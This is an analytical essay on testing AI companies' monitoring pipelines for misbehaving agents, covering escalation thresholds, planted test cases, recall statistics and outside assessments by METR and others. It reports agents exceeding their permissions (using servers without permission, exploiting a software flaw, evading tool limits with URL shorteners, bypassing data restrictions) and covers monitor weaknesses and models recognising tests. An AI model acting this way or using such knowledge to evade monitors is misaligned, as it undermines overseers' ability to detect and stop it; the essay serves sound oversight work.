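Sharing warnings more widely creates security risks. Transcripts can contain customers' data, passwords and details of unfixed security flaws. Internal agents with access to company messages could also learn what the monitors look for. If 200 people can read a sensitive case instead of 10, there are 20 times as many accounts through which it could leak.

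Intelligence agencies use a "tear line" to separate the sensitive part of a report from a version that more people can see. An AI company could similarly tell everyone responsible for a network that an agent had used a certain server without permission, but show the transcript and the password only to investigators. The shorter version still has to contain enough detail for its readers to act. "An agent behaved unexpectedly," for example, would be too vague.

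Wider sharing can also make each reader feel less responsible, as seems to have happened with the CIA cables. Adding one person who is required to respond would usually be better than giving 50 more people access to the case. Others should receive it if they have missing information or control a system that the agent could reach.

Too many escalations create a different problem, because senior people get used to false alarms just as reviewers do. Chorev notes that a lower threshold for warnings brings both the "cry wolf" effect and a heavy economic cost. He still favors a lower threshold for Israel, which he considers too vulnerable to risk a higher one. An AI company can set a different threshold for each type of flag.

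Escalation often takes little work. If reviewers escalate five of their 50 weekly cases and each takes a senior person half an hour, the total is two and a half hours a week. Escalating ten would take another two and a half hours, which seems worthwhile if it catches even one serious case a year. The same five cases would be far more disruptive if each one woke the duty officer at night or stopped a large training run.

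A team can therefore allow escalations freely when someone only has to read a case, and be stricter about those that interrupt people or stop expensive work. It should tell reviewers quickly when an escalation was unnecessary but not count it against them, or they will soon learn to keep quiet. It should also check how often reviewers use the route around their superiors. Several uses a month might mean that one manager dismisses too much. If nobody has used it in a year, someone should ask the reviewers privately whether they know about it and would dare to use it.

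## Testing the whole pipeline with planted cases

A monitoring pipeline can miss most real cases even if every stage passes its own test. At Pearl Harbor the radar at Opana worked and its operators reported the Japanese aircraft, but nobody warned the gun crews. A check of the radar alone would have found nothing wrong. AI developers can test the whole chain by planting made-up cases at the start and counting how many lead someone to act.

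### Why testing each stage is not enough

Losses compound across stages, so a pipeline can miss most real cases even when each stage catches most of those that reach it. If monitors read 90% of agent activity and flag 90% of the real cases in it, the second filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the rest, the pipeline catches only about 45% of real cases.

A developer that tests only its monitor will probably try to improve the monitor. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would increase the pipeline's overall recall to only 50%, while raising the reviewers' recall from 70% to 90% would increase it to 58%.

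Multiplying the stages' averages can also mislead, because cases that are hard for one stage are often hard for the next. In this invented example, half of the real cases are blatant and half are subtle, and each stage has the same average as before.

| | Blatant cases | Subtle cases | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors read | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Monitors flag | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| The filter keeps | 100% | 60% | 80% |
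| Reviewers escalate | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| The whole pipeline catches | 90% | 17% | 54% |

The pipeline catches 54% of cases instead of 45%, but about nine in ten of the cases it misses are subtle. Testing each stage on its own would not reveal this unless every test used the same cases and reported the subtle ones separately.

Testing each stage separately also misses faults in the connections between stages. A filter can pass a flag to a queue that nobody has checked since a reorganization, or a summary can omit the one detail that would have alarmed a reviewer. Such faults are plausible. In its risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same rigor would be insufficient for more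 capable models.

### Running an end-to-end test

The team first chooses about 100 cases to plant, ranging from skipped permission checks to tampering with safety tests, with obvious and subtle versions of each type. Some runs should last many hours, since monitors miss more in long transcripts. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs, because current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. Cases copied from those incidents would be too easy to catch, so some should leave much less evidence.

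One way to make a realistic case is to take a real, harmless run and change what the agent did at one point, so that hours of ordinary work surround the misbehavior. If the team only edited the transcript, a careful reviewer would check the network logs, find no record of the agent's connection, and reasonably dismiss the flag. Acting out the misbehavior in an isolated copy of the real environment can prevent this by producing matching telemetry. The agent, its project and its owner also need entries in the company's directories.

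Some planted cases should have a harmless twin, in which the agent does nearly the same thing with permission. If reviewers escalate 70% of the bad cases but also 60% of the twins, they can barely tell the two apart, so their 70% recall is much less impressive than it looks.

Planted cases should enter the pipeline where agents' real transcripts do. They should cover every platform and project, and some should arrive at night and on weekends. Where monitors read only a small sample, most planted cases would go unread. The team can instead use its records to calculate the share of transcripts that monitors read, put all the planted cases in the sample to measure the share that the pipeline catches, and multiply the two to estimate the overall detection rate.

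Reviewers should know that the team plants cases, but not which cases are planted or when to expect them. Keeping the program secret would damage trust once reviewers found out. Two coordinators can keep the list of planted cases on a system that no agent can reach. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical security infrastructure. The list should get the same protection.

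When a reviewer escalates a planted case, the coordinators let it continue until someone decides what to do. They then step in before anyone shuts down a real project or calls an outside company.

A testing program could lead people to mistake a real case for a test. On September 11, 2001, when air traffic controllers reported a hijacking to the military, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The military had an air defense exercise scheduled that day, but the 9/11 Commission found that it had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff were on duty. An AI team can reduce the risk by requiring everyone to treat each case as real. The coordinators should wait until someone has recorded a decision before confirming that a case was planted.

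The team then follows every case to its end. With the rates from the first example, the results for 100 planted cases might look like this.

| Stage | Cases left | Cases lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team plants the cases | 100 | |
| A monitor reads the transcript | 90 | 10 |
| The monitor flags it | 81 | 9 |
| The second filter keeps the flag | 65 | 16 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 45 | 20 |
| Someone orders the agent stopped before the deadline | 36 | 9 |

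For each case, the team should record when the misbehavior happened, when the monitor flagged it, when a person first looked, and when someone ordered the agent stopped. Without these times, the nine cases in the last row would count as successes, although the damage might already have spread.

### How many planted cases a test needs

If a pipeline misses 5% of cases, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. So if a team plants 59 cases and the pipeline catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. To show a lower miss rate, the team needs many more cases.

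| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses |
| --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, if the pipeline catches every planted case, the number of cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a given limit is about three divided by that limit. A 5% limit requires 59 cases if none are missed, 93 if one is missed, and 124 if two are missed. The team has to choose the number before it starts, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps planting cases until the result looks good.

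In most first tests, the pipeline will miss far more than 5% of the planted cases. If 45 of 100 planted cases reach escalation, the true share is probably between 35% and 55%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the pipeline has a serious problem. A small test is much less informative about a good pipeline. If 16 of 20 cases reach escalation, the true share could be from about 56% to 94%.

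The results apply only to cases like the ones planted. If the team spreads 59 cases evenly over six types of misbehavior, each type gets about ten, and a pipeline that catches all ten cases of one type may still miss up to 26% of such cases. Cases that share a template also provide less information than their number suggests. If one person writes 59 versions of the same file deletion, the pipeline will probably catch or miss nearly all of them, so the test is closer to one case than to 59.

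Planting 100 cases need not take much of the reviewers' time, because they never see the cases that the monitor or filter drops. In the example above, 65 of 100 cases reach a reviewer. If reviewers set aside eight of their 50 weekly readings for planted cases, the team could plant about 12 a week and finish in just over eight weeks.

The test also affects reviewers' recall, because reviewers who see eight real-looking cases a week expect to find something. Their recall would probably fall if planting stopped, so a developer that tests for two months and quotes the result for the rest of the year is likely to overstate how well its reviewers are doing. It therefore makes sense to keep planting cases at a steady rate.

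### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with planted transcripts, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks, but their published figures don't show how many of these transcripts make it through the later stages. Anthropic may not know this itself, since it has said it had not extensively evaluated its summarizing and human review steps.

Without the missing figures, readers can't tell how much the whole pipeline catches. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks. If the filter and the reviewers each forward 95% of the real cases they receive, the pipeline catches 81% of the real cases that the monitor reads. If they each forward only 50%, it catches 23%.

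GovAI makes five recommendations to developers:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs the company monitors in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of the attacks sent to reviewers they escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a misaligned model might really carry out.

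An outsider could use the first three figures to do the multiplication at the start of this section. The fifth is the hardest to carry out, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to compare with the synthetic ones. Developers could at least publish a few sample cases and say who wrote them.

In its five recommendations, GovAI asks for the time to detection but not the time from detection to stopping the agent. The second delay was by far the longer when an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. A company could score well by escalating almost everything, so it should also report how reviewers handled harmless cases.

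### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to the digest *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also thinks they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. Anthropic thinks it could probably still prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts, but it is less confident if the misalignment were pervasive.

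Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than it did from the public evidence alone.

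METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. Anthropic may also have evidence about its monitoring that it left out of the report.

Both sides agree that the risk was probably low in July 2026, but they disagree about why, which affects how long that conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much covert harm, each more capable model weakens the argument. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that capabilities double roughly every four months. Safety will then depend more on monitoring, and it is hard to know how much monitoring can contribute until someone has tested the later stages. Planted cases can show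 what would probably happen to the evidence if a model were misaligned, though they can't show whether it is.

### Airport checkpoints and clinical laboratories

One of the two kinds of planted cases that airports have long used is a fictitious weapon added to an X-ray image. It tests the person watching the screen, but not whether the machine would show a real weapon clearly or whether anyone searching the bag would find it.

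Undercover testers can check the whole process by carrying banned items through a checkpoint. In 2015, leaked results showed that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department's inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that his office's covert tests examined the checkpoint as a whole and had found failures in the technology, the procedures and the work of the staff. Planted flags, like the projected weapons, test only the people doing the reviewing. They are useful, but an AI developer should also send some planted cases through the whole pipeline from the start.

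Clinical laboratories have the advantage of being tested by outsiders. Under US rules, an approved program sends each laboratory a set of samples, usually five, three times a year for most kinds of regulated tests. The laboratory must handle them like patients' samples and may not compare results with other laboratories before the deadline. To pass, it generally needs to get 80% right, but 100% for blood types, because a mistake there can kill someone. An AI developer could set a higher pass mark for cases of severe misbehavior.

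With only five samples, however, a laboratory that gets 70% of samples right would pass a single round about 53% of the time. A more serious problem is that staff usually know which samples are tests. In a study published in 1985, the US Centers for Disease Control had drug treatment clinics send disguised samples to 13 laboratories. Some laboratories missed every sample of certain drugs, and the researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. This is good evidence for keeping AI reviewers unaware of which cases are planted, though drug testing has changed a great deal since then.

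### Planted cases that are easy to recognize

AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation of its own assessment. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

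The problem is smaller for planted cases because they test the pipeline, not the agent, which has finished by the time a monitor reads the transcript. But the monitors are AI models too, and they could respond to signs that a transcript is artificial. A monitor might flag a transcript because it looks like a test, which would make measured recall too high, or treat it as harmless for the same reason, which would make measured recall too low.

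Harmless twins help detect this. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the bad planted cases and 30% of the twins, but only 0.1% of ordinary transcripts. Some of the difference between the twins and ordinary transcripts is expected, since the twins contain suspicious-looking actions. The team can check what explains the rest by planting some rewritten transcripts that contain nothing suspicious. If the monitor flags many of those, it is reacting to the way the team makes its cases.

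The team can run a similar check with people by showing 20 planted and 20 genuine transcripts to a few staff members who don't review flags and asking them which are which. Someone who guesses will get about 20 right, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. If several people do that well, the planted cases need more work. The team should also ask them what gave the cases away, which might be something as simple as an unusually tidy project name.

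Reusing real incidents solves part of the problem because nobody has to invent them. A team can change the names and details of an old case and send it through the pipeline again. Anthropic's most worrying break-in is a good candidate because it would test whether the monitor still accepts the agent's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Misbehavior nobody thought to plant

A harder objection is that people can plant only the kinds of misbehavior they have thought of. A monitor's designers are likely to write cases that match its instructions, so the test may mostly confirm that the monitor does what they intended. A pipeline could catch 299 planted cases in a row and still miss every instance of a new kind of sabotage.

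Having a wider range of people write the planted cases helps a little. The team could ask security engineers, researchers from other groups and outsiders to write cases without seeing the monitor's instructions. If the monitor catches 95% of the cases its designers wrote but only 60% of the others, the 60% figure is probably the better guide to how well it will catch something unexpected.

The team can also test the pipeline against past misbehavior. When someone discovers a new kind of misbehavior, the developer can search old transcripts for more cases, as Anthropic did in its scan of 481 million transcripts. The team can then check whether the pipeline flagged each case at the time. But a retrospective scan can't find a kind of misbehavior that nobody has recognized yet.

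Near misses are another source of cases, because they are much more common than disasters. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of low-impact misbehavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified every agency concerned. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins.

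For each near miss, a team can ask which stage detected it, what prevented serious harm, and what would have happened if the agent had more access. The team can then write a more dangerous version to plant. For example, if an agent submitted an unwanted form on a public website, the agent in the planted case could submit a form that changes a supplier's bank details.

Near misses can also help estimate recall. Suppose monitors flag 36 near misses in a month, employees separately report 20, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the 20 that employees reported, or 60%. If the monitors caught the same share of all near misses, there were about 60 in total (36 ÷ 0.6). The two lists contain 44 different cases, so about 16 went unnoticed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

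The estimate assumes that employees notice cases independently of whether the monitors flag them. In practice, both will tend to catch the obvious cases, which makes the monitors' recall look too high and the number of unnoticed cases too low. GovAI made essentially this objection when OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported. A team should therefore treat 60% as an upper estimate of recall.

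### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can look for problems that insiders have stopped noticing, but they need to see how the pipeline works in practice. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. The first one at an AI developer took place in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

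Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research later did a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found a number of new weaknesses in its monitoring as of July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

Both exercises were short, and Anthropic's covered only part of its monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment instead, so that evaluators can follow changes and check whether fixes work. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would say whether the removed material mattered to their conclusions.

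Anthropic has moved in this direction. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that outsiders with deep access can publish conclusions based on information the company can't release because it is commercially sensitive or malicious actors could use it. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

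Access doesn't make evaluators fully independent. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR disclosed the compromises it had made. Any company could have left without the public finding out until it approved the use of its private information. METR also needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. For the same reason, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, but it stands by what it published.

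Redactions can also leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

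Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies don't make structured safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. That seems fair for broad claims such as "the risk is low," but end-to-end recall could be an exception. An evaluator could check each case behind a claim such as "Reviewers escalated 45 of 100 planted cases, and in 36, someone ordered the agent stopped in time."

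An embedded team would therefore be well placed to run the planted-case test. The evaluators could write at least half the cases, choose the dates without telling the monitoring team, and keep the list themselves. The developer would still need to check each case for safety and have someone ready to intervene if a planted case began to disrupt real work.

The agreement should settle in advance what the evaluators may publish. Descriptions of the cases could help an agent avoid detection, so the developer has a good reason to redact them. It has much less reason to redact the number of planted cases of each severity, how many the pipeline lost at each stage, and how long the rest took to reach someone who could stop the agent. Those numbers would not help a competitor build a better model.
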